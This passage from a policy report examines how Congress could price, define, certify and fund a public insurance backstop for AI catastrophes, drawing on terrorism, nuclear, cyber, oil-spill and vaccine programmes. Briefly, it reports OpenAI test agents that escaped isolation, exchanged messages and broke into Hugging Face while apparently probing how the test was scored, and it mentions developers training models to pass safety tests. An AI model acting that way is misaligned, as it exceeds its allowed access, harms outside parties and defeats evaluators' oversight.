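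This works for failures common enough to appear in tests, but it is much harder to do for catastrophes. If a system passes all of *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A model that resists 10,000 attempts to extract dangerous instructions might therefore fail 3 times in 10,000. If people made a million similar attempts in a year, up to about 300 could succeed.

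An agency could instead break a disaster into steps and estimate each one. The expected yearly loss from terrorists using a model is roughly *N* × *f* × *s* × *D*, where *N* is the number of serious attempts, *f* is the chance that the safeguards fail, *s* is how much the model's help raises the chance that an attack succeeds, and *D* is the damage from a successful attack. With 20 attempts, a 5 percent chance that the safeguards fail, a 1 percentage point increase in the chance of success and $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. If the increase is only 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss falls to $100 million, and nobody can safely run an experiment to find out which figure is right.

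Nuclear insurers faced a similar problem and did fairly well. According to Trout and colleagues, the insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report at the time estimated once in 20,000. A later study found that the insurers' figure was of the right order of magnitude. But serious incidents are much more common than disasters large enough to exhaust private cover, so this is better evidence that insurers can price the lower layers of cover than that they can price the most extreme losses.

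Financial markets might provide another estimate of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. The interest rate they demand would indicate how likely they think the disaster is. Trout and colleagues doubt the rate would reveal much, because investors know far less than developers and would need the same costly assessments as an insurer.

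An agency can be more confident about how two developers' risks compare than about the total risk. If one developer's safeguards fail in 10 percent of tests and another's fail in 5 percent, the first should pay at least twice as much, whatever the true values of *s* and *D*. Attackers would probably prefer the weaker model, which would justify an even larger difference in premiums. The agency could therefore set the general level of premiums by judgment and still use test results to charge safer developers less. Nuclear insurers vary their premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineers' inspections.

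If premiums depended on test results, developers would have a reason to train their models to pass the tests without making them safer. The agency would need to keep some tests secret. It would also need to repeat testing after every major update, or a premium set in January might be based on a model that nobody was using by June.

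## Defining and certifying an AI catastrophe

Congress could use test results to help price public cover, but it would also have to decide when the cover pays out. The trigger is the legal condition an event must meet, and certification is an official's formal finding that the event has met it. Victims can wait years for payment if the trigger is vague, while a narrow trigger can exclude the kind of disaster Congress meant to cover.

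### The parts of a trigger

A trigger can have seven parts. The table compares the terrorism program's trigger with the test for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the finding that strips nuclear operators of most of their usual legal defenses. The terrorism terms are from the current statute, which the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026) reprints. Most of the nuclear terms are from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (1980) decision on Three Mile Island.

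| Part | Terrorism | Nuclear accident |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A violent or dangerous act by people trying to coerce the public or the government | Radioactive material escapes from where it belongs |
| Size of loss | More than $5 million in property and casualty losses | Substantial radiation and substantial damage |
| Time window | None for certification | None in the statute; NRC staff counted six weeks of releases as one accident |
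| Territory | The United States, plus certain aircraft, ships and diplomatic missions abroad | Anywhere outside the plant site |
| Certifying official | The Treasury Secretary, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security | The NRC |
| Deadline | None | One that the NRC can extend |
| Court review | None | None |

Certifying an act of terrorism makes federal money available, while the nuclear finding only makes lawsuits easier to win.

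### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013, two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. The Treasury never certified the attack as an act of terrorism. According to GAO's *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020), state officials found $2.1 million of losses in the types of insurance the federal program covers, less than half the $5 million minimum for certification.

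The Treasury could have announced this, but it reviewed the bombing internally and didn't tell the public about the review or why it had stopped. In September 2014, 17 months after the attack, a Boston lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014) thought the Treasury might not have decided yet.

The silence mattered because many insurers' terrorism cover depended on certification. WGBH reported that insurers had not paid claims from businesses that had bought this cover. But ordinary policies generally exclude terrorism, so a late certification could have given insurers grounds to refuse claims from businesses without it, as a risk managers' association pointed out in Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015). A lawyer quoted in Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* therefore called the lack of certification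 a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses.

An AI backstop could avoid this problem by using certification only to decide whether the government reimburses an insurer, not whether the insurer pays its customer. Otherwise, insurers could exclude "certified AI catastrophes" from their policies, and customers would lose private cover for any event the government certified.

Boston also shows that insured loss is a poor measure of harm. This would matter even more for AI, because an insurer's loss can't exceed the policy limit. If a developer has $300 million of liability cover and its model causes $1 trillion of harm, the insured loss is still $300 million. A $25 billion trigger that counted only developers' insured losses might never be met, so Congress should count all the damage developers are liable for, insured or not.

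### Three Mile Island

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took 385 days to decide that the Three Mile Island accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. It opened the process in July 1979, nearly four months after the accident, and held a hearing in November at which seven people spoke. In March 1980, its *Determination of Extraordinary Nuclear Occurrence* (1980) set a deadline of 18 April for the decision, which the NRC announced two days early.

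The accident did not meet the radiation test. NRC staff calculated doses for an imaginary person who kept moving to wherever the radiation was strongest, and even those doses were 4 to 25 times lower than the thresholds.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made no finding on whether the damage was substantial. Residents were suing over mental suffering, lost business and lower property values, and the NRC thought only long litigation could establish what those losses were worth. Congress had wanted a quick finding to help people with their lawsuits, but part of the test depended on amounts that the lawsuits would have to determine.

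Claimants still had access to insurance money after the decision, and insurers had already covered most of the losses directly tied to the evacuation. But defendants kept their usual defenses in the remaining lawsuits. It is unclear how many more claimants would have won with a favorable finding, because the finding would not have settled whether the accident caused their injuries.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admitted in 1980 that its damage test needed improvement. Twenty years later, its staff were still dealing with a 1979 petition from Public Citizen on the Three Mile Island accident and with proposed changes to the criteria. An NRC staff paper recommended withdrawing the proposed changes. Public Citizen's *21 Years Later, Government Denies Three Mile Island Accident Was Extraordinary* (2000) reports that the agency then rejected the petition. Still, the NRC had published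 its reasons in 1980, so claimants and the federal court in Harrisburg at least knew which rules applied.

### Merck and the NotPetya malware

The drug company Merck spent more than six years in a dispute over whether a cyberattack counted as an act of war, with roughly $1.4 billion of insurance cover at stake. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya entered its network through accounting software. It infected 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2023), and eventually more than 40,000.

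Merck had property insurance from 26 companies. When it claimed for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack, most of them cited an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts, according to Claims Journal's *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn’t Apply to NotPetya Attack* (2023). A consultant for the insurers reported that Russia had probably organized the attack. Many insurers settled, but eight were still contesting the claim when a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck in 2023. The court held that the exclusion did not cover a cyberattack on a nonmilitary company, even if a government had launched it.

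New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Merck and the remaining insurers settled in January 2024. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) notes that the terms are confidential. The Record's *Merck settles with insurers who denied $700 million NotPetya claim* reports that the insurers had denied nearly $700 million in cover. Waiting six and a half years for $700 million costs about $228 million at 5 percent simple interest. Many companies smaller than Merck could not survive such a delay.

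The settlement also left other companies without a ruling from the state's highest court. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank, told the Treasury that there is still no settled case law on what counts as cyber war for insurance purposes.

CSIS uses the Merck dispute to argue that Congress should define an AI catastrophe precisely in advance, because otherwise litigation over the trigger could take up the program's first decade. Precise wording would help more with disputes about what the law means than with disputes about facts, such as who launched an attack or where the loss occurred. NotPetya spread through Merck's network to 64 countries, so a backstop limited to American losses would have required working out how much of the damage was in the United States.

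### What the 2026 terrorism bills would change

The House bill would require the Treasury to publish a notice within 30 days of starting to consider certification, as its regulations already do, and to decide within 90 days of that notice (Congressional Record, 2026). If the Treasury lacks information, it could extend the process to as late as 365 days after the damage. The committee's version had no such extension. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that the House loosened the timeline at the Treasury's request.

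Suppose an attack happens on 1 March and the Treasury starts considering certification on 1 May. It must publish its notice by 31 May and decide within 90 days of publication. If it publishes on 31 May, it must decide by 29 August, though with an extension it could wait until the following 1 March.

If the Treasury published a notice about an event in the preceding calendar year but had not certified it, the bill would also require the Treasury to explain why in its regular reports to Congress on the program. The bill originally proposed raising the minimum loss for certification to $25 million, but the House Financial Services Committee reduced that to $10 million.

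These changes might have made little difference after Boston, because the bill sets no deadline for starting the process. The Treasury treats its internal review as a separate stage before the public one, and it ended the Boston review before the public stage. The bill would allow but not require the Treasury to announce that it isn't considering an event. The Treasury could stay silent again unless it changed its procedures or a court read the bill more strictly.

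In Britain, when the administrator of the terrorism insurance program requests a formal review, the Treasury has 21 days to decide, up from 10 before 2015. GAO reports that officials chose this limit to give police time to investigate while still getting claims paid quickly. An AI scheme should likewise let insurers or victims request a review that triggers a deadline.

Under the House bill, the Treasury can no longer certify an event after the deadline passes. That protects taxpayers, but it lets an official refuse payment by doing nothing. An AI law could instead treat a missed deadline as approval. Officials would then have a reason to decide on time, although the government would sometimes pay for an event that did not qualify.

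The House's deadlines may not become law. IA Magazine's *House Passes Terrorism Insurance Reauthorization* (2026) reported that the Senate proposal at the time was a seven-year extension with none of these changes.

### An official's judgment or an automatic test

An official can recognize a kind of disaster that Congress did not foresee. But the Treasury has a conflict of interest, since it decides whether it will owe money, and no court can overturn its decision. Court review would protect claimants from an unfair refusal, but it could lead to years of litigation, as in Merck's case. A reasonable compromise for AI would allow appeals but continue payments while they are pending.

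The official also needs information from other agencies, which may not know what to provide. The Treasury expected its contacts at the Department of Homeland Security to share information about a possible terrorist attack, but those contacts told GAO that their only role was to report whether an attack involved technology covered by the SAFETY Act. An official certifying AI catastrophes would depend on the developer's records, so the law should require the developer to hand them over quickly.

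The Foundation for Defense of Democracies proposes a federal cyber backstop that would replace certification with an automatic test based on industry-wide losses. It argues that most cyberattacks on American companies probably wouldn't qualify as terrorism. The proposal wouldn't require anyone to determine an attacker's motive, but it would still exclude acts of war.

If an automatic test counts every claim, ordinary losses can add up to enough to trigger payment. The foundation estimates that American cyber insurance claims were about $3 billion in 2023. If AI claims started at that level and grew by 25 percent a year, they would pass a $10 billion trigger in six years, even without a catastrophe. Under the foundation's proposal, the Treasury would set the program's terms by regulation, so it could raise the trigger as the market grew. Congress could also count only losses with a common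 cause, but someone would then have to decide which claims shared one.

A backstop also needs an estimate of the loss before courts have decided most claims. If a disaster causes $30 billion of damage but developers and insurers pay only $1 billion in the first year, a $25 billion trigger based on payments could take many years to reach. A trigger based on an independent estimate could release money within months, and the government could correct the amount later. Some catastrophe bonds already use outside estimates of the insurance industry's total loss.

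### Two definitions of an AI catastrophe

Trout would apply his liability rules to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. He suggests the criteria might include the amount of damage, particular technical failures, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) and harm to particular targets, such as critical infrastructure. He does not set a threshold or say who would apply it.

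CSIS proposes that Congress specify a category of foundation model failure, a threshold for total losses and an official to certify them. Its definition determines when the government pays, while Trout's, much like the nuclear finding, determines who is liable and on what terms. The table shows how the definitions and the terrorism program might apply to three events.

| Event | Trout | CSIS | Terrorism program |
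|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Possibly, as a near miss | Almost certainly not | No |
| A fault in one model harms thousands of firms | Yes, if the losses are catastrophic | Yes, if the official treats them as one event | No |
| A terrorist releases a pathogen with a model's help | Yes, if the model contributed enough | Doubtful if the model did not malfunction | Yes, if the attacker meant to coerce the public or the government |

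### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 11–13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

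The terrorism program would not apply, because nobody was trying to coerce the public or the government. CSIS's definition would almost certainly exclude the intrusion too, because the federal layer would start above an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. Excluding it is reasonable for a fund meant to compensate victims of a catastrophe.

Trout's definition is harder to apply. An official would have to judge what else 700 agents could have done with their access, and how easily. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at 1 percent and another at 20 percent, the definition would not settle whether either figure was high enough. A dollar threshold can't identify near misses, because they cause too little damage to reach it. Congress could instead list events such as AI agents breaking into an outside company's systems. The Hugging Face incident would clearly qualify, but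 so would many trivial intrusions.

Under Trout's liability rules, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving that OpenAI was careless. That seems fair and would cost taxpayers nothing, but a developer that knew a near miss would make it strictly liable might investigate less thoroughly, or argue that the incident had never been dangerous. Near misses would be a better trigger for compulsory reporting and an outside investigation than for strict liability.

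### A fault in one model

Suppose an update to a widely used model causes accounting agents at 20,000 companies to overpay suppliers. The companies lose an average of $1.5 million each, or $30 billion in total. Both definitions seem to fit, and because the public layer starts at $25 billion, the government should pay the $5 billion above that.

The result could change if the losses accumulate slowly. If companies lose $10 billion a year for three years, the losses will never reach $25 billion under a test that counts each year separately. Congress could instead count all losses caused by the faulty update, whenever they appear. Congress would still need to set a final date for claims so that insurers know when their liability ends.

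The official must also decide whether the companies suffered one event or several. If three versions of the model had the fault and caused losses of $12 billion, $10 billion and $8 billion, treating each version as a separate event would leave all three below the threshold. The NRC faced a similar problem at Three Mile Island, where it decided to treat any later releases above its limits as separate incidents. For AI, the law could count losses from the same underlying fault as one event, even if the fault appears in several versions.

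Findings about causation could also reduce the total. If investigators found that 30 percent of the losses came from companies' own mistakes, the model would account for only $21 billion, and the public layer would pay nothing.

Congress can make disputes over the loss estimate less important by paying only for losses above the threshold. With a $25 billion threshold, raising the estimate from $24.9 billion to $25.1 billion would then increase the government's payment by only $100 million. Under the terrorism program, by contrast, the Treasury pays nothing if industry losses for the year are $199 million, but if they are $201 million, it pays 80 percent of each insurer's losses above its deductible. If an AI program copied this design on a larger scale, a small change in the estimate could change the government's payment by billions of dollars.

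### An AI-assisted pathogen release

CSIS's requirement of a model failure might exclude an attack in which a terrorist uses a model's help to release a pathogen, though this could cause far more harm than a faulty accounting agent. If the model gave instructions it should have refused to give, its safeguards failed. But it might have answered a series of questions that each seemed harmless, or the terrorist might have removed the safeguards from a model on a private computer. Trout's suggestion to list types of threat works better here, because a biological attack could qualify even if the model worked as designed.

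Causation is harder to establish. Suppose the attack had a 2 percent chance of success without the model and a 3 percent chance with it. Of 100 attempts made with the model's help, about three would succeed, and about two of those would have succeeded anyway. The chance that any one successful attack would have failed without the model is therefore about one in three. In general, if *p*₀ is the chance of success without the model and *p*₁ the chance with it, this chance is (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁.

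Civil courts usually require proof that a claim is more likely true than not, so on these numbers a victim would lose. A victim could win on this evidence alone only if the model more than doubled the attacker's chance of success. A trigger based on whether the model gave substantial help would avoid this result, and Congress could define substantial help by the type of information the model provided. The public layer would then pay for some attacks that would have succeeded without AI, but victims would not have to prove that the attack would have failed without the model, which nobody can know.

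Investigators may also need years to identify the attacker. After someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators in 2001, the government took nearly seven years to name the person it held responsible. Under the House bill's rules, a Treasury review opened promptly after the attack would have had to end within a year. No deadline would have protected the victims from delay if the Treasury had waited to open its review until it knew who sent the letters. The difficulty of identifying attackers is one reason an AI trigger should not depend on motive. Another is that a person who releases a pathogen out of hatred or despair may want nothing from the government.

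If the attacker did mean to coerce the government, the attack could fall under both the terrorism program and an AI backstop. Congress might try to prevent double payment by excluding certified terrorism from the AI backstop. But that could leave many victims with nothing from either program, because commercial policies often exclude biological losses.

A better rule would let the AI backstop pay whatever the terrorism program does not cover, and prevent anyone from collecting twice for the same loss. If both programs applied, the Treasury could pay first and decide later which one to charge. That decision would affect who repays the money, because the terrorism program recovers its costs from businesses that buy insurance, most of which are not involved in building AI.

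## Paying for the public layer

Once an official certifies an AI catastrophe, the government may owe tens of billions of dollars. It can collect the money from AI developers in advance, bill them afterward, or pay from general tax revenue. The nuclear pool's retrospective premiums and the terrorism program's recoupment come after the event. Britain's terrorism insurance pool and two American compensation funds collect in advance.

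### Before the disaster, after it or from taxes

Suppose there are five equally large developers, and one goes bankrupt after causing a disaster that costs the public layer $10 billion. If the industry pays afterward, the four survivors owe $2.5 billion each and the developer at fault contributes nothing. If all five had instead paid $200 million a year into a fund for the previous ten years, the fund would hold the full $10 billion, including $2 billion from the developer at fault. If taxpayers pay, the cost is about $75 per American household.

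| | Levy in advance | Bill to the industry afterward | General taxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money ready on the day | Whatever the fund has saved so far | None, unless the Treasury lends it | As much as the law lets the Treasury spend |
| Incentive to take care | Strong if the levy follows risk, absent if it is flat | Some, since rivals have a reason to watch one another | None |
| Fairness between careful and careless firms | Depends on the levy's base | Poor, because survivors pay for the firm at fault | Poor, because both kinds of firm pay nothing extra |
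| Risk that payers are insolvent | Low, since they have already paid | High if the whole industry crashes | Very low |

General taxation is the fastest source of funds and the least likely to run out, because the Treasury can borrow within days. One can also reasonably argue that the public should bear part of the cost if it enjoys most of AI's benefits. But a developer that never pays for the guarantee has no reason to reduce the chance of a claim on it.

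A levy in advance is the only method that reliably collects from a developer that later goes bankrupt, but the fund takes ten years to fill. If the chance of a disaster is 1 percent a year, there is a 9.6 percent chance that one will happen during that time, and the fund would hold only $3 billion after three years. A new fund therefore needs permission to borrow from the Treasury and repay the loan from later levies. If those levies are too low, the fund could build up a large debt, as the flood program did when it came to owe $22.5 billion.

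### Pool Re

Britain combines a prepaid fund with a Treasury loan. Insurers set up Pool Re with the government in 1993, after an IRA bombing campaign had left businesses in major cities unable to insure their buildings. Member insurers pay it premiums and can claim from it when their terrorism losses exceed their retentions. Pool Re's annual report (2026) lists the money available after an attack, as of March 2026.

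| Source, in order of payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Members' retentions | £0.45 billion |
| First part of Pool Re's fund | £0.45 billion |
| Catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurance | £2.75 billion |
| Rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion |
| Premiums that Pool Re has already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion |
| Treasury loan | Unlimited |

The American terrorism program charges insurers nothing in advance, but Britain's Pool Re pays the Treasury half of its premiums and a quarter of its surplus. In the year to March 2026, these payments were £131.9 million and £101.2 million, or £233.1 million in total. The Treasury lends Pool Re money if an attack's losses exceed the £13.1 billion available from other sources. If those loans averaged £20 billion, annual payments of £233.1 million would cover one every 86 years. The payments could be adequate even if such attacks were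 more frequent, because Pool Re would have to repay the loans.

The £2.37 billion is less dependable than the rest because, although Pool Re can claim it after an attack, the Treasury has already received the money and may have to borrow to give it back. Pool Re holds its own £7.4 billion in investments it can sell, mostly bonds, with around 10 percent in shares. An AI fund should probably hold no shares, since an AI disaster could cause the stock market to fall just as the fund needed to sell.

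Private reinsurance could help an AI fund through its early years. Pool Re spent about £52 million on reinsurance in 2025–26, or about 2 percent of the cover it bought. Reinsurers would surely charge more to cover AI losses, if they sold cover at all. But even at 8 percent, a young fund with $1 billion could buy $500 million of cover for $40 million, leaving it with $1.46 billion to pay out.

Pool Re has paid £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993 and has never used the Treasury loan. Its record is good evidence that an industry will keep paying for a guarantee over three decades, but no disaster has been large enough to test the guarantee. Its reach is also limited. Pool Re estimates that 95 percent of small and medium-sized businesses have no terrorism cover, and its chief underwriter says cost has been the main obstacle.

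### The oil spill fund

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays for cleanup and damages in the United States when the company responsible doesn't, then tries to recover the money from that company. Congress began taxing oil at 5 cents a barrel to finance the fund in 1990, the year after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons in Alaska. The tax later rose to 9 cents. The fund had $9.6 billion by September 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025).

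Most of that money would be unavailable after a catastrophe. Congress limits spending on any one spill to $1.5 billion so that a single disaster can't empty the fund. The *Deepwater Horizon* spill cost BP and other companies about $67 billion in 2018 dollars. If they had been bankrupt, the fund could have covered only about 2 percent of that under today's limit. A limit like this makes sense for a fund that has to cover many spills. An AI catastrophe fund would exist mainly for one enormous event, so it should be able to spend everything it has.

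Congress has also let the tax expire three times. It lapsed at the end of 1994, and the fund was down to $485 million by 2006, when Congress reinstated the tax. It lapsed again for all of 2019, which probably cost the fund about $500 million, based on an earlier Congressional Research Service estimate of how much the tax would add in a year. It expired most recently on 31 December 2025, so the IRS set the combined federal petroleum tax for 2026 at 18 cents a barrel instead of 27.

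The fund earned $362 million in interest in 2024, more than it had been spending each year, so there is some case for letting the tax lapse. But if the tax stops when the fund looks full, companies are no longer charged for the risk they create, and Congress may be slow to restart it.

Even when it is in force, the tax doesn't match the risk very well. The rate is the same whether the oil is in a well-maintained tanker or a neglected one. Crude from oil sands has been exempt since a 2011 IRS decision, although the fund can pay to clean it up. The fund also covers cargo ships, which don't pay the tax, as Argus Media reported during the 2019 lapse. Argus also noted that refiners and importers usually pass the tax on to their customers. AI developers would do the same with a levy where they could. That isn't a problem if riskier models become more expensive as a result, but a flat levy would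 raise the price of every model equally.

### The vaccine fund

The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program shows how a prepaid fund handles thousands of separate claims. In the 1980s, lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the American vaccine market, so Congress created a fund that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove negligence. A tax on vaccines pays for it. Britt Rizek, an official at the agency that runs the program, gives the rate as 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents (*Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, 2025), so a dose against measles, mumps and rubella carries a tax of $2.25.

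Congress originally tried to tax each vaccine according to its risk. The rates ran from 6 cents a dose for a diphtheria and tetanus vaccine to $4.56 for one that also protected against whooping cough and had led to many of the lawsuits. In 1997, Congress replaced these rates with the flat rate, which is simpler but no longer gives manufacturers a lower tax for making a safer vaccine.

By September 2025, the federal vaccine injury compensation program had made 12,409 payments totaling $4.89 billion, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF. The program's fund still held $4.66 billion, enough for almost 15 years at the 2025 rate of spending. Yet claims generally take two to three years. The law allows only eight officials to decide them, so more money alone would not speed up payment. An AI fund would need both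 money and people ready to assess claims.

The fund is also vulnerable to changes in what it covers. Allies of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, want to add as many as 300 conditions to the list of injuries that the program presumes vaccines caused. KFF reports concerns that adding a condition as common as autism, which no credible evidence links to vaccines, could make the fund insolvent. At the average payment so far, about 12,000 extra awards would empty it. A full AI fund would attract similar claims, for instance from workers who lost their jobs to AI or companies with ordinary software losses. A narrow trigger would help protect the fund from such claims.

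Small taxes can build large funds if disasters are rare, and eventually the investments earn more than the tax does.

| | Pool Re, 2025–26 | Oil spill fund | Vaccine fund, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | £7.4 billion | $9.6 billion (2024) | $4.66 billion |
| Yearly income from premiums or tax | £267 million | About $500 million (2020 estimate) | $131 million |
| Yearly investment income | £494 million | $362 million (2024) | $169 million |

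### What an AI levy could tax

A tax on barrels of oil or doses of vaccine works because officials can count the units and because more units usually mean more accidents. AI has no equally good unit, but a legislature could choose from at least six tax bases.

**Training compute** is the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. It is fairly easy to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 percent of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. An agency would have to decide whether to count failed runs, or the computing an older model used to write training data for the new one.

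Developers could avoid a training levy by renting a data center abroad and bringing home the finished model, which is only a file. Congress could tax every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, but American officials would struggle to check foreign records. A developer could also train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the ability for a fraction of the compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, so a levy based on training compute tracks how much harm a model could do, but it doesn't account for the model's safeguards.

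At least one published proposal uses compute to divide costs. Friedman's formula for billing a bankrupt developer's rivals might include computing power, but he would send the bill after a disaster instead of taxing compute every year. Trout's plan for government-sold insurance uses effective compute only to decide who must buy cover.

**Inference compute**, the computing a model uses when it runs, is the closest equivalent to barrels and doses. The more often people use a model, the more chances it has to fail. This base also counts a developer's internal use, which matters because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test, without paying customers. Cloud providers already measure usage to bill for it. However, a developer could serve Americans from Canada, and a model's answers are harder to stop at the border than an oil tanker. Nobody can count the use of a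 published model on private computers. The base also treats equal amounts of computing the same, whether people use it to plan holidays or design a pathogen.

**Revenue** is the easiest base to audit, and it tends to reflect ability to pay. If the levy applied to sales to American customers, companies could not reduce it by moving offices abroad. It would be harder to stop a company like Google from crediting income from an AI product to advertising or cloud storage. Revenue is also about as poor a measure of danger as inference compute, and a levy based on it would miss a startup that gives away a dangerous model.

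**Capital spending** is probably the worst indicator of danger among the six. It appears in company accounts, but often not in those of the company developing the AI. A developer that rents its computing would owe nothing directly, while the data center's owner would pay the levy even if the center mostly ran ordinary software. The levy would also push away investment that governments generally want, because companies can build abroad.

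**Insurance premiums** have an advantage over every measure of size because they reflect an insurer's opinion of the risk. Pool Re's payments to the British Treasury are based on premiums. But AI premiums are too small to build a large fund quickly. If five developers each paid $24 million a year, the earlier estimate for $300 million of cover, and the government took half, it would collect $60 million a year and need 167 years to save $10 billion. To save that much in ten years, it would have to charge developers more than eight times their premiums, and they would buy less insurance unless the law required it. Premiums also reflect only the losses that private insurers cover, so they may be a poor guide to the risk of the much larger losses above that level.

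**Assessed risk** is an agency's own estimate of how much each developer is likely to cost the public layer. It tracks danger most closely but is the hardest to measure. Trout and colleagues recommend that the industry develop a rating schedule for AI agents, modeled on the one insurers use to grade local fire protection. A schedule gives points for specific features, so a developer can see which improvements would lower its bill. But it could reward features that are easy to score instead of those that prevent disasters. If developers needed a good rating to sell in the United States, they could not avoid the assessment by moving abroad.

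### Dividing $1 billion a year

Building a $10 billion fund over ten years takes $1 billion a year before interest. If the fund earns a yearly return of *r*, the annual contribution needed to save *F* in *n* years is *Fr*/((1 + *r*)*ⁿ* − 1). At 4 percent, that is about $833 million.

The industry can afford a charge of $1 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported, and the charge would equal 0.14 percent of that. Few companies would move a data center to another country to avoid it. But the $10 billion it would raise in ten years is small relative to the possible losses. In the first example of a $100 billion disaster, the public layer owed $75 billion. Saving that much in ten years would take $7.5 billion a year, which is still only about 1 percent of the four companies'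 planned investment.

The base matters more to individual developers than the total does. Suppose, using invented figures, that only two developers pay the $1 billion, one large and careful and the other small and careless.

| Base | Large, careful developer | Small, careless developer | Levy on large developer | Levy on small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 80 units | 20 units | $800 million | $200 million |
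| Inference compute | 70 units | 30 units | $700 million | $300 million |
| Revenue | $60 billion | $20 billion | $750 million | $250 million |
| Capital spending | $90 billion | $10 billion | $900 million | $100 million |
| Insurance premiums | $30 million | $20 million | $600 million | $400 million |
| Assessed risk (expected yearly cost to the public layer) | $100 million | $400 million | $200 million | $800 million |

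The small developer creates four-fifths of the risk but pays less than half the levy on every base except assessed risk. A levy based on insurance premiums undercharges it because it buys less cover than the large developer. The large developer buys $500 million of cover at 6 percent, while the small one buys $200 million at 10 percent. If the law required both to buy $500 million at those rates, the small developer would pay $625 million of the levy.

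Congress might compromise by taxing compute and adjusting the rate for risk, but the adjustment would have to be very large. A surcharge of about a third, like the one for the riskiest banks in 1993, would raise the small developer's share of a training levy from $200 million to only $252 million. For its payment to match its share of the risk, the developer would have to pay 16 times as much per unit of compute as its rival. An agency would find it hard to defend that difference in court using evidence as uncertain as AI safety tests. With politically realistic adjustments, the levy would therefore still depend mostly on how much compute a developer used.

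If Congress fixes the total raised by a levy on assessed risk, one developer's safety improvements can also raise another's bill. If the small developer improves its safeguards and halves its expected cost to $200 million, its share of the $1 billion falls from $800 million to $667 million, but the large developer's bill rises from $200 million to $333 million even though its own risk hasn't changed. Congress could instead fix the rate at $2 for each dollar of expected cost. The small developer would then save $400 million a year by halving its risk, and the large developer's bill would stay the same. The fund would collect $600 million that year instead of $1 billion and fill more slowly, but it would also have less risk to cover.

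The levy should continue after the fund reaches its target, since developers will still be creating risk. Pool Re keeps charging premiums and returns some of its surplus to members; its latest dividend was £86.4 million. An AI fund could return money in proportion to revenue, so developers would still save by becoming safer. But in the example, returning a full year's levy that way would leave the large developer $550 million better off at the small one's expense. If the small developer were a startup, that would look like a subsidy to an established rival, and Congress might prefer to spend the surplus on safety research.

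## Why some backstops are enacted and others are not

All of these funding plans require an act of Congress. Congress created a backstop for nuclear accidents before any full-scale civilian reactor was running in the United States, and one for terrorism about 14 months after the September 11 attacks. It has not created one for pandemics, even after COVID-19 closed much of the economy in 2020, or for catastrophic cyberattacks, although federal agencies have been studying a cyber backstop since 2022.

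### Nuclear power and terrorism

In 1957, Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors, and the companies had said they would probably refuse without protection from liability. Utilities, suppliers and insurers all wanted much the same law. They met little organized opposition, partly because few Americans lived near a reactor at the time.

Congress had no record of accidents at commercial reactors when it passed the Price-Anderson Act. Its main evidence was WASH-740, a government study published six months earlier, which estimated that a severe accident could kill up to 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The property damage alone was more than 12 times the $560 million the Act made available. But acting early let Congress ask for something in return, and the Act required a committee of outside experts to review the safety of each proposed power reactor and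 publish its findings.

The terrorism program was a response to real estate deals that had already stalled. President Bush put their value at more than $15 billion, a figure from a survey by the real estate industry's own lobby. Property owners, lenders, insurers and construction unions all pressed for a bill. The Consumer Federation of America objected that insurers could carry more of the risk themselves.

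The House passed its version of the terrorism insurance backstop on 29 November 2001, less than three months after the September 11 attacks. The final law took another year, mainly because the House bill also limited lawsuits and punitive damages, which most Senate Democrats would not accept. The compromise let victims seek punitive damages but barred the Treasury from paying them. An AI bill that combined a backstop with limits on liability could easily stall over the same dispute.

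### The pandemic bill of 2020

In May 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney of New York introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act. It copied the structure of the terrorism program but offered insurers much better terms. Insurers could choose whether to take part, and the program would have covered future pandemics under business interruption policies, which replace the income a company loses when it has to close.

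| | Terrorism program | Pandemic bill |
|---|---|---|
| Industry losses that trigger payment | $200 million | $250 million |
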